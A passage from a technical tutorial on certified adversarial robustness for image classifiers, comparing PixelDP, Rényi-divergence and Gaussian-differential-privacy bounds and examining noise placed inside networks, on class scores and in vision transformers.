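It is enough to prove this inequality for the noisy image, because no computation on the output of a private procedure can make it less private (the post-processing property). The network's only input is the noisy image, so its scores have the same guarantee whatever its architecture.

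The inequality concerns probabilities, but the prediction depends on averages. Lecuyer and colleagues connect the two with a short lemma. For any random quantity between 0 and 1, the average equals the area under the curve of $P[A_k(x) > t]$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The privacy inequality holds at every $t$, so

$$E[A_k(x)] = \int_0^1 P[A_k(x)>t]\,dt \le \int_0^1 \left(e^{\epsilon}P[A_k(x')>t]+\delta\right)dt = e^{\epsilon}E[A_k(x')]+\delta.$$

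The roles of $x$ and $x'$ are interchangeable, so the lemma limits movement in both directions. The top class $k$ keeps an expected score of at least $e^{-\epsilon}(E[A_k(x)]-\delta)$ on the altered image, and any other class $i$ reaches at most $e^{\epsilon}E[A_i(x)]+\delta$. The label can't change if the lower limit for $k$ is above the upper limit for every other class. Multiplying through by $e^{\epsilon}$ gives the PixelDP condition:

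$$E[A_k(x)] > e^{2\epsilon}\max_{i\ne k}E[A_i(x)] + (1+e^{\epsilon})\,\delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a prediction is certified only if the top class's score exceeds 0.186 plus 7.39 times the runner-up's score. When only two classes receive votes, the top class needs just over 90% of them.

The $\delta$ in this condition is a term in the threshold, not the probability that the certificate is wrong. The condition is exact for any $\delta$, and the certificate can be wrong only because the expected scores are estimated by sampling. So $\delta$ can be as large as 0.05 or even 0.25 here, whereas someone protecting a database would pick a value far smaller than one over the number of records.

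### Noise, attack size and epsilon

PixelDP meets the privacy inequality with the classical Gaussian mechanism, whose noise now also scales with the attack size $L$ that it is built for:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\Delta L}{\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon \le 1.$$

When the noise is added directly to the image, the sensitivity $\Delta$ is 1. At $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives $\sigma \approx 2.54L$, so an attack size of $L = 0.1$ requires $\sigma \approx 0.25$. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same $2.54L$ for vision transformers.

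In PixelDP, whether a smaller $\epsilon$ is a stronger guarantee depends on what stays fixed. This may surprise people who know differential privacy from databases, where they expect a smaller $\epsilon$ to be stronger. If $\sigma$ is fixed at 0.25 and $\delta$ at 0.05, then $L = \sigma\epsilon/2.54$, so $\epsilon = 1$ covers changes up to 0.099 and $\epsilon = 0.5$ covers only half that distance. A smaller $\epsilon$ requires a closer match between output distributions, and with the same noise, only images that are closer together match that well. If $L$ is instead fixed at 0.1, the noisy copies of the two images have to overlap more, which takes more noise. Going from $\epsilon = 1$ to $\epsilon = 0.5$ then doubles $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.51.

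A smaller $\epsilon$ also makes the condition easier to pass. If the runner-up scores 0.1, the top class needs a score of 0.92 at $\epsilon = 1$ but only 0.40 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore choose the best $\epsilon$ for each image by finding the largest $L$ at which the condition still holds. An image with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 passes up to $\epsilon \approx 0.75$, which gives a radius of 0.074 at $\sigma = 0.25$. An image with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 would pass at a much larger $\epsilon$, but the Gaussian formula only holds up to $\epsilon = 1$, which limits the radius to 0.099.

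Some of that can be recovered by choosing $\delta$ per image as well. Cohen and colleagues did this when they rewrote the PixelDP bound in their own notation, by setting $\delta$ to the largest value the condition allows:

$$R = \sup_{0<\epsilon\le \min\left(1,\,\frac12\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\right)} \frac{\sigma\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln\left(\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^{\epsilon})}{p_A-e^{2\epsilon}p_B}\right)}}.$$

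The limit $\epsilon \le 1$ caps this radius at $0.57\sigma$, which the formula gives for a classifier that returns the same class on every noisy copy, so that $p_A = 1$ and $p_B = 0$. For the same classifier, the exact formula gives a certified radius of $3.81\sigma$ with 100,000 draws.

### A bound from Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the pair $(\epsilon,\delta)$ with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For an order $\alpha > 1$ it is

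$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln E_{u\sim P}\left[\left(\frac{Q(u)}{P(u)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the outcomes that $Q$ makes much more likely than $P$ does.

Their argument compares two divergences. One is the least divergence that could change the winner. Starting from vote shares led by $p_A$ and $p_B$, the cheapest way to unseat the top class is to bring the two leaders to a tie and rescale every other class by the same factor. That costs a divergence of

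$$-\ln\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\left(\tfrac12\left(p_A^{1-\alpha}+p_B^{1-\alpha}\right)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right).$$

The other is the divergence an attacker can actually cause. Two Gaussian clouds with the same $\sigma$ and centres $r$ apart have a divergence of exactly $\alpha r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and running a classifier on samples from them can't increase it. If this is below the cost of a tie, the label is safe. Solving for $r$ and choosing the best order gives

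$$R = \sup_{\alpha>1}\;\sigma\sqrt{-\frac{2}{\alpha}\ln\left(1-p_A-p_B+2\left(\tfrac12\left(p_A^{1-\alpha}+p_B^{1-\alpha}\right)\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)}.$$

This bound has no limit like the one on $\epsilon$, so it keeps growing as $p_A$ approaches 1. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues used it with $\sigma = 0.7$ to guarantee at least 51% accuracy against every change shorter than 1.4. PixelDP could not have certified any image at that distance, because the largest radius it can certify with $\sigma = 0.7$ is 0.40.

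*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines a guarantee that limits the Rényi divergence at all orders together, and proves that it implies an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee for every $\delta$. An $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee implies the Rényi one only when $\delta = 0$. For Gaussian noise, then, the Rényi description contains information that a single pair $(\epsilon,\delta)$ omits.

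### The exact radius as a privacy guarantee

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their improved proof, which finds the worst possible classifier, didn't involve differential privacy. Five years later, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that the same radius can be derived from differential privacy if its definition is based on guessing games.

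An observer sees one noisy image and has to guess whether it came from $x$ or from the altered image $x+v$. The observer can raise a false alarm, by guessing "altered" when the image was $x$, or miss an alteration. Privacy here means that an observer who rarely raises false alarms must often miss alterations. The general version, $f$-differential privacy, uses a curve $f$ that gives the lowest possible miss rate for each false-alarm rate.

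For Gaussian noise one can write the curve down. As in the earlier proof, only the position along $v$ matters. In units of $\sigma$ it follows a standard normal distribution centred on 0 for $x$ and on $\mu = r/\sigma$ for $x+v$. The best strategy is to guess "altered" above some cutoff $t$. A false-alarm rate of $a$ puts the cutoff at $t = \Phi^{-1}(1-a)$, and the observer then misses with probability $\Phi(t-\mu)$:

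$$G_\mu(a) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu\right).$$

A procedure is $\mu$-Gaussian differentially private ($\mu$-GDP) if no observer can beat this curve when telling apart its outputs on any two neighbouring inputs. If two images count as neighbours when they differ by a change of length at most $r$, then adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image is therefore $\mu$-GDP with $\mu = r/\sigma$.

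A classifier can serve as the observer. Read every label other than $c_A$ as the guess "altered". On $x$ this happens with probability at most $1-p_A$, which is the false-alarm rate. The miss rate is the probability that the classifier still returns $c_A$ on the altered image, and the curve says it is at least

$$G_\mu(1-p_A) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

For the runner-up, read the label $c_B$ as the guess "altered" and everything else as "unaltered". The false-alarm rate is now at most $p_B$, so the classifier returns $c_B$ on the altered image with probability at most

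$$1-G_\mu(p_B) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

These are the same two limits as in the earlier proof, so they give the same radius $R$. They match because the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives both the best observer here and the worst classifier in that proof.

In the guessing game with $p_A = 0.99$ and two classes, an attacker succeeds only if the classifier acts as a detector that catches at least half of the changes with a 1% false alarm rate. At $\sigma = 0.25$, no detector can do this for changes shorter than 0.58, so the certified radius is 0.58.

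Lyu and colleagues wanted the differential privacy version because privacy guarantees combine simply over several steps. This lets them certify classifiers that choose a later noisy step based on the result of an earlier one.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives the radius from each formula at $\sigma = 0.25$, assuming $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known exactly. The values of $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are chosen to maximise each bound.

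| $p_A$ | $p_B$ | PixelDP | Rényi | Gaussian differential privacy (exact) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.139 | 0.477 | 0.582 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.074 | 0.172 | 0.192 |

In the first row, the best choice for PixelDP is $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta \approx 0.246$. The radius falls to 0.099 at $\delta = 0.05$ and to 0.052 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a typical value for protecting training data. The best Rényi order in that row is about 1.4.

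Li and colleagues similarly compared their bound with PixelDP's over a grid of probabilities. Theirs was always higher, and more than twice as high when $p_A$ and $p_B$ were far apart. They acknowledge that the later bound of Cohen and colleagues is tighter than theirs in l2 distance.

In the last row, the remaining 30% of the votes go to other classes, and the Rényi bound comes within about 10% of the exact radius. This is the older bound that Cullen and colleagues found better than the shorter formula in such cases, but the full formula is better than both.

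### Where the looser bounds lose

PixelDP stops certifying the first image at a distance of 0.139, where even the worst possible classifier gives the top class 96% of the votes. Two separate steps in the argument make the bound this loose.

One is the noise formula. Two clouds with $\sigma = 0.25$ and centres 0.139 apart satisfy the privacy inequality at $\epsilon = 1$ with $\delta \approx 0.013$, but the classical formula only promises $\delta \approx 0.246$, about twenty times as much. The exact value for Gaussian noise is

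$$\delta(\epsilon) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\epsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\epsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\epsilon}{\mu}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

Using this instead of the classical formula in the PixelDP condition raises the radius from 0.139 to 0.33. Every $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 gives that radius, and larger values give a smaller one.

The rest of the gap, from 0.33 to 0.58, arises because the condition applies the privacy inequality to the votes for the top class, although the votes against it give a tighter bound. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, if the top class has 99% of the votes, applying the inequality to them guarantees that it keeps at least $e^{-1}(0.99-0.05)$, or 35%. If the inequality is applied instead to the 1% of votes against the top class, they can grow to at most $0.01e+0.05$, or 8%, so the top class keeps at least 92%.

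A single privacy statement is enough to reach the exact radius if we apply the inequality to the votes against and let $\epsilon$ go above 1. At a distance of 0.58, the noise satisfies the inequality with $\epsilon = 2.71$ and $\delta = 0.35$, so the votes against can grow to at most $14.97 \times 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.50$, which is exactly a tie. The right $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ depend on $p_A$ and $p_B$, so we need the smallest $\delta$ for every $\epsilon$, a curve called the privacy profile. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a certificate from the whole profile and shows that the profile contains the same information as the guessing-game curve. Its theorem also allows negative $\epsilon$, which has the same effect as switching to the votes against.

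Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a check on this explanation. PixelDP's guarantee for it has $\delta = 0$ and no upper limit on $\epsilon$, so any looseness must come from the condition. When one of two classes gets 99% of the votes and the noise has scale $\lambda$, PixelDP certifies changes whose absolute values sum to up to $2.30\lambda$. Li and colleagues' bound for Laplace noise, which is exact for two classes, gives $3.91\lambda$. The condition therefore reduces the radius by about 40% here too.

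The Rényi bound loses its 18% for a different reason. It assumes that the classifier could preserve all of the divergence between the two noise clouds, but reducing a noisy image to a single label always destroys some of it. At order 1.4, clouds 0.58 apart have a divergence of 3.79, while a change in the vote from 99–1 to 50–50 has a divergence of only 2.55. The bound therefore certifies only up to a distance of 0.477, where the divergence between the clouds reaches 2.55. Even the worst classifier would still give the top class 66% of the votes at that distance.

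Sampling can widen the gap further. Lecuyer and colleagues estimate the expected scores with confidence intervals that work for any score between 0 and 1, such as those from Hoeffding's inequality. With ten classes and 300 draws, the 95% interval extends 0.10 either side of the estimate. With 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, it extends 0.007, so an observed 0.99 gives a lower bound of 0.983, compared with 0.989 from the Clopper-Pearson bound for votes. Even with the exact formula, the looser bound reduces the radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ from 0.57 to 0.53.

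I see no reason to use the looser bounds for one round of Gaussian noise on the image. They are still useful when several kinds of randomness combine, as when an attacker can alter both the training data and the test image. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) value Rényi divergences because they combine easily across independent steps, though tight certificates need the family of divergences that underlies the privacy profile.

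Older PixelDP results for noise added to the image probably understate how stable those classifiers were. The looseness comes entirely from the analysis, so applying the exact formula to the same network and noisy scores gives a larger radius without retraining.

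## What does noise inside the network or on its output certify?

The theorem for input noise applies to any list of numbers with Gaussian noise added, not just images, so the noise can go after the network's first layer, halfway through, or on the class scores at the end. The theorem then gives a radius for changes to those numbers. An attacker changes the image, so the radius has to be converted into a distance between images. The conversion depends on how much the layers before the noise can magnify a change.

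### The sensitivity rule

Split the network into the layers before the noise, $u$, and the layers after it, $h$. The noisy network returns $h(u(x)+z)$, where $z$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The sensitivity of the first part is

$$\Delta = \max_{x\ne x'} \frac{\|u(x)-u(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

A function with sensitivity at most $\Delta$ is also known as $\Delta$-Lipschitz. If an attacker changes the image by a distance $r$, then $u(x)$ moves by at most $\Delta r$. The theorem, applied to $h$ at the point $u(x)$, guarantees the label as long as this movement is shorter than the usual radius. Dividing by $\Delta$ gives the radius for the image:

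$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2\Delta}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares under the internal noise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.99$ and two classes, the radius is 0.58 if $\Delta = 1$, 0.29 if $\Delta = 2$ and 0.058 if $\Delta = 10$. Without a known upper bound on $\Delta$, the certified radius is zero at any noise level, even if the votes are unanimous.

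Shrinking the output of $u$ to reduce $\Delta$ doesn't help. Halving the output halves $\Delta$, but the same noise is then twice as large relative to the signal. Only the ratio $\sigma/\Delta$ matters, so designers usually fix $\Delta$ at 1.

For a linear layer, $\Delta$ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the most the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has sensitivity 1. Multiplying the sensitivities of successive layers gives an upper bound on their combined sensitivity, but this bound is often far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true sensitivity is 1, but the product is 4. Lecuyer and colleagues found that such bounds get looser with every layer and don't seem to work for batch normalisation, a common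 rescaling step. They recommend adding the noise early.

They also warn that a skip connection, which passes values around some layers, voids the guarantee if it carries values from before the noise to after it, because the later layers then receive a copy of the signal without noise.

During training, a network can most easily offset noise of a fixed size by making its signal larger, which raises $\Delta$ and silently invalidates a certificate that assumes $\Delta = 1$. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore adjust the weights after every training step to bring the sensitivity back to 1. The certificate requires noise only at prediction time, but certified accuracy was close to zero when they trained without noise.

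If the layer before the noise is linear, internal noise in principle has no advantage over noise on the image. Suppose that $\Delta = 1$, so the layer doesn't stretch anything. When the layer is applied to a noisy image $x+z$, the output noise has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction. Adding enough noise to bring it to exactly $\sigma$ everywhere reproduces the internal design's noisy values. A classifier with input noise can therefore do whatever the internal design does, with the same $\sigma$ and the same radius. In directions that the layer shrinks, internal noise destroys more information than input noise.

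The practical reasons to put noise inside the network are speed and the ability to reuse a trained classifier with little further training. Lecuyer and colleagues trained a small auto-encoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with noise after its first layer. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, a large pre-trained ImageNet classifier, which then needed only brief fine-tuning.

### Smoothing halfway through the network

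Certification takes up to 100,000 passes through the network for each image, but if the noise is added halfway through, the first half has to run only once. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) built networks this way in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*. They used convolutions that preserve the length of their input exactly, and an activation function that does the same by sorting small groups of numbers. They also made each skip connection a weighted average of its two branches. These choices guarantee that the first part of the network has a sensitivity of at most 1, so the radius in the middle of the network is also valid for the image.

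The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Where the noise enters | Accuracy when trained and tested without noise | Accuracy with noise | Average certified radius | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 93.2% | 80.8% | 0.472 | 11.2 |
| After 1 of 18 layers | 93.2% | 80.2% | 0.478 | 12.7 |
| After 5 of 18 | 91.3% | 79.7% | 0.475 | 10.4 |
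| After 9 of 18 | 86.9% | 77.6% | 0.444 | 7.9 |
| After 13 of 18 | 79.4% | 71.3% | 0.387 | 6.1 |

Accuracy falls from 93.2% to 79.4% even without noise, so most of the loss seems to come from the length-preserving layers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that these layers are hard to train because batch normalisation is unavailable, and that a network restricted to them can represent fewer functions.

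Adding noise after nine layers cuts certification time by only about 30%. Using 10,000 draws instead of 100,000 would cut it by about 90%, and the largest radius CERTIFY could report at this noise level would fall only from 0.95 to 0.80.

On ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues report that latent smoothing cut the time per image from roughly 91 seconds to 47. These timings are more believable than their ImageNet radii, which look too large. At $\sigma = 1$ they report an accuracy of 69.2% and an average certified radius of 2.12 for the ordinary input-noise classifier, so the correctly classified images would have an average radius of about 3.1. That requires the network to give the same label to about 99.9% of extremely noisy copies of a typical image. The same calculation on CIFAR-10 gives an average radius of 1.1.

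"Latent-space smoothing" can also mean a certificate that doesn't cover arbitrary changes to pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture. The method adds Gaussian noise to the latent code, generates a picture from each noisy code and takes the label a classifier gives most often. The radius formula is the usual one, with no division by $\Delta$, because the attacker changes the latent code itself. A certified radius of 0.3 means that no shift of the code by less than 0.3 changes the label. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who alters pixels to make a picture that no nearby code produces. Zhang and colleagues use the certificate to compare how classifiers respond to meaningful changes in a picture, and distance between latent codes is the right measure for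 that.

### Noise on the class scores

The noise can instead be added at the very end of the network. The network computes a score for each class, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to each score, and predicts the class with the highest noisy score. $\Delta$ is then the sensitivity of the whole network, because the whole network comes before the noise.

Take two classes whose scores differ by a margin $m$. The difference between the two noise terms has standard deviation $\tau\sqrt2$, so the higher-scoring class wins a single draw with probability

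$$p_A = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\tau\sqrt2}\right).$$

Putting this into the sensitivity rule, with $\tau$ in place of $\sigma$, gives

$$R = \frac{\tau}{\Delta}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = \frac{\tau}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{m}{\tau\sqrt2} = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,\Delta}.$$

The noise level has cancelled out. More noise makes each unit of $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ worth more, but it lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by exactly the same factor.

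The same radius follows without any noise. The shortest shift that closes a gap of $m$ between two scores lowers the higher one by $m/2$ and raises the lower one by $m/2$, so its length is $m/\sqrt2$. A change of length $r$ to the image moves the scores by at most $\Delta r$, so the label cannot change until $\Delta r$ reaches $m/\sqrt2$. This is the Lipschitz margin bound, which *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states in the same form. Computing it takes only one pass through the network.

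Sampling makes the noisy version worse. The table shows the radius that CERTIFY would typically report with 100,000 draws and $\alpha = 0.001$ when $m = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, for which the exact radius is 0.707.

| Output noise $\tau$ | $p_A$ | Reported radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | almost exactly 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.69 |
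| 2 | 0.638 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.528 | 0.58 |

When $\tau$ is small, all the votes agree and the radius reaches its sampling limit of $3.81\tau$. When $\tau$ is large, $p_A$ is so close to one half that the sampling error is a large part of its margin over one half, and above about $\tau = 58$ CERTIFY would usually abstain. Even at the best $\tau$, 100,000 draws give a slightly smaller radius than one can compute directly from the scores.

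With more than two classes, the noisy version certifies a smaller radius than the noise-free bound, even with unlimited sampling. Suppose there are ten classes and all nine rivals are tied, one point behind the leader. The full formula with $p_A$ and $p_B$ gives a radius of 0.63 at $\tau = 0.25$, 0.56 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.52 at $\tau = 1$. The noise-free bound is 0.707, because an attacker only has to lift one rival past the leader. The noisy vote shares don't contain enough information about the scores to recover this bound. If one rival is close and the others are far behind, the result is nearly the same as for two classes.

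Input noise avoids the problem because it creates a limit on sensitivity that the network didn't have. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that the smoothed scores $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ each have a sensitivity of at most $1/\sigma$, so dividing their margin by $2/\sigma$ gives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues. Input smoothing is therefore also a margin bound. Noise on the scores comes after the network has magnified the attacker's change, so the limit on sensitivity has to come from the weights.

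That guarantee is weak for an ordinary deep network. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds on the sensitivity of a whole network are easy to state but "often much too loose". If the best provable sensitivity bound is $\Delta = 1{,}000$, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 0.0007, less than a fifth of the 1/255 step between adjacent values of a single pixel.

Noise on the scores can still hinder some attackers who lack access to the weights. They can estimate gradients by comparing the scores of nearby images, and the noise makes these comparisons unreliable. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that small amounts of noise cut the success rate of one such attack to 1%. But an attacker with full access to the model got around the defence by averaging over 100 samples. This is expected, since averaging recovers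 the noise-free network, which still has adversarial examples.

### Accuracy with noisy scores

Noise on the scores doesn't change the majority vote, because the class with the highest score before the noise is also the most likely winner after it, for any number of classes. A single noisy draw is less accurate. With two classes and a margin of 1, one draw returns the higher-scoring class 92% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$ and 76% of the time at $\tau = 1$.

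Single draws matter when noise is added for privacy, because a user could average many draws to remove it. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*, added noise to the class scores of four classifiers. Without noise, accuracy was 71.8% on CIFAR-10, 59.1% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small image in 100 classes), 98.4% on MNIST and 97.1% on AG-News, a set of news articles. Their privacy budget limits how much information the output carries about the sensitive input, so its values can't be compared with $\epsilon$. As they tightened the budget, accuracy fell on all four datasets with every method they tried.

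They also proved that, under certain conditions, the smallest noise that meets a loose enough budget never changes the predicted class. This noise adds the same random amount to every score, which hides the overall level of the scores but not the winning class. It doesn't improve robustness either, because every vote is identical to the noise-free prediction.

### Output noise on top of input noise

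Suppose that a classifier already uses input noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, and that an image has $p_A = 0.95$. The shorter formula gives a radius of $0.5 \times 1.645 = 0.82$. Now the system also randomises its answers. With probability $q$ it replaces each vote with a label drawn at random from the ten classes. The top class keeps $(1-q)$ of its votes and gets a tenth of the random ones, so its share becomes

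$$p_A' = (1-q)\,p_A + \frac{q}{10}.$$

At $q = 0.2$ the share is 0.78 and the radius falls to 0.39. At $q = 0.5$ the share is 0.525 and the radius is 0.03. Above $q \approx 0.53$ the share is less than one half and CERTIFY abstains.

These radii are valid, since the theorem allows a random base classifier as long as its answers are independent. But they are smaller than necessary, because the formula treats every vote against the top class as if it could become a vote for a rival as the image changes, although the random votes don't depend on the image. Using the runner-up's share as well recovers part of the loss. If one rival holds the other 5% of the original votes, the formula with both shares gives 0.58 at $q = 0.2$ and 0.38 at $q = 0.5$.

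A certifier who knows $q$ can recover nearly everything by solving the equation for $p_A$:

$$p_A = \frac{p_A' - q/10}{1-q}.$$

The random labels add the same amount to every class, so the same class wins the vote with or without them, and the radius for $p_A$ applies in both cases. In practice, one computes the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for $p_A'$ and puts it into this formula. The only remaining drawback is that dividing by $1-q$ magnifies the sampling error. The last column below gives the radius this would typically produce with 100,000 draws.

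| Random labels $q$ | Noisy share $p_A'$ | Radius from the noisy votes, if $p_A'$ is known exactly | Corrected radius with 100,000 draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.780 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.185 | none | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.109 | none | 0.19 |

The corrected radius is 0.68 even when nine votes in ten are random. But the number of draws matters more than usual, and with 1,000 draws at $q = 0.5$ the corrected radius is only about 0.52.

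The correction fails if $q$ is unknown or varies from image to image, because the certifier would then subtract the wrong amount. It also fails if the system adds noise once, to the final vote count, and gives the same stored answer to every repeated query. Repeated queries then give no independent answers to average, so they cannot show whether the stored answer is the true winner.

Gaussian noise on the scores of each noisy copy is harder to undo than random labels. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and there are two classes. One network has a margin of 1 in favour of the top class on every noisy copy of the image, so the top class would get 100% of the votes without score noise. Another network has an enormous margin in favour of the top class on 76% of the copies and an equally large margin against it on the rest. With score noise, the top class gets 76% of the votes in both cases. Someone who sees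 only the labels can't tell the networks apart, even if they know $\tau$, so they can certify only the radius for a 76% share, which is 0.35 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

Score noise can change which class wins the vote. If a class leads by 0.1 on 60% of the copies and trails by 10 on the other 40%, it wins without score noise, but with $\tau = 1$ it gets only about 32% of the votes and loses.

The noisy scores are more useful than the labels because the noise has mean zero, so it leaves each class's average score unchanged. Certificates based on average scores, like PixelDP's, therefore still work if the scores are between 0 and 1 before the noise is added. The extra sampling error is $\tau/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.003 for $\tau = 1$ and 100,000 draws.

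### Noise inside vision transformers

In a September 2026 study, Yan and colleagues applied PixelDP to vision transformers, producing the largest recent set of measurements for internal noise. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and uses a linear layer, the patch embedding, to turn each patch into a list of numbers. A series of attention blocks then updates each patch's numbers using those of the other patches.

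Yan and colleagues put the noise directly after the patch embedding and reset that layer's sensitivity to 1 after every training step. When they put it after the first attention block instead, accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, stayed at about 97% at every noise level they tried. Noise in that position certifies nothing, because standard attention has no finite sensitivity when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Accuracy stayed high because the network had learned to absorb the noise during training. Pixel values are limited, so a finite bound could exist in principle, but Yan and colleagues know of none simple enough to enforce during training. If internal noise doesn't reduce accuracy at any level, that is a reason to check the sensitivity.

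For the small images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, they trained a small transformer (ViT-Tiny) from scratch and compared it with ResNet-50, a convolutional network with the noise added after its first layer. For ImageNet, they followed Lecuyer and colleagues in placing an auto-encoder before the classifier, which was either Inception-v3 or a larger transformer, ViT-Base. They set the noise for attack sizes $L$ of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.08, 0.25, 0.76 and 2.5. The table shows accuracy on a single draw of Gaussian noise.

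| Dataset | Network | No noise | $L = 0.03$ | $L = 0.1$ | $L = 0.3$ | $L = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 91.6% | 83.0% | 68.1% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Tiny | 92.9% | 84.8% | 70.2% | 43.0% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 68.7% | 57.5% | 39.5% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-Tiny | 72.8% | 56.2% | 39.7% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 97.1% | 96.7% | 94.9% | 85.2% | 50.8% |
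| SVHN | ViT-Tiny | 97.0% | 95.2% | 83.5% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 77.8% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet | ViT-Base | 81.1% | 79.3% | 77.0% | 71.7% | 51.8% |

$L$ is the attack size used to set the noise. An image is certified at $L$ only if the top class has a large enough lead, so these figures are not certified accuracies at that distance.

The small transformer loses much more accuracy than the ResNet at the same noise level, although the two start within about two points of each other. On ImageNet the two networks lose almost the same amount, 4.1 and 4.2 points at $L = 0.1$. Yan and colleagues attribute the similar losses to the shared auto-encoder, since the networks behind it only process its noisy output. The ImageNet classifiers also keep about 65% of their noise-free accuracy at $\sigma = 2.5$, which fits Cohen and colleagues' argument that larger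 images tolerate more noise.

Each figure comes from one training run, and runs can apparently vary a lot. Yan and colleagues repeated the experiments with a second calibration, based on Gaussian differential privacy, which uses practically the same noise ($\sigma = 2.5L$ instead of $2.54L$). Most results changed by less than a percentage point, but on SVHN at $L = 0.3$ the transformer scored 41.9% instead of 19.6%. The most common digit makes up 19.6% of the data, so the network with the lower score had learned to give the same answer every time.

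With Laplace noise and PixelDP's original way of limiting sensitivity, the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 28.9% even at $L = 0.03$. That limit shrank the patch embedding's output to about 4% of the size of the noise. Limiting the largest singular value instead, as for Gaussian noise, brought accuracy back to 85.5%. The original Laplace certificate doesn't cover this version, so Yan and colleagues derived one that does. At the same $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, it requires noise with about 1.5 times the standard deviation of Gaussian noise.

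They also compared this repaired Laplace model with ordinary input smoothing on CIFAR-10, training a ViT-Tiny for 400 epochs in both cases. The input-noise model used Gaussian noise with $\sigma \approx 0.25$, and the Laplace model was built for $L = 0.1$. Averaged over many draws, the two are almost equally accurate, but their certified accuracies differ widely.

| | Averaged prediction | Certified at 0.02 | Certified at 0.03 | Certified at 0.05 |
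| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise on the image | 81.57% | 77.63% | 77.01% | 75.75% |
| Laplace noise after the patch embedding | 81.14% | 69.27% | 64.41% | 51.65% |

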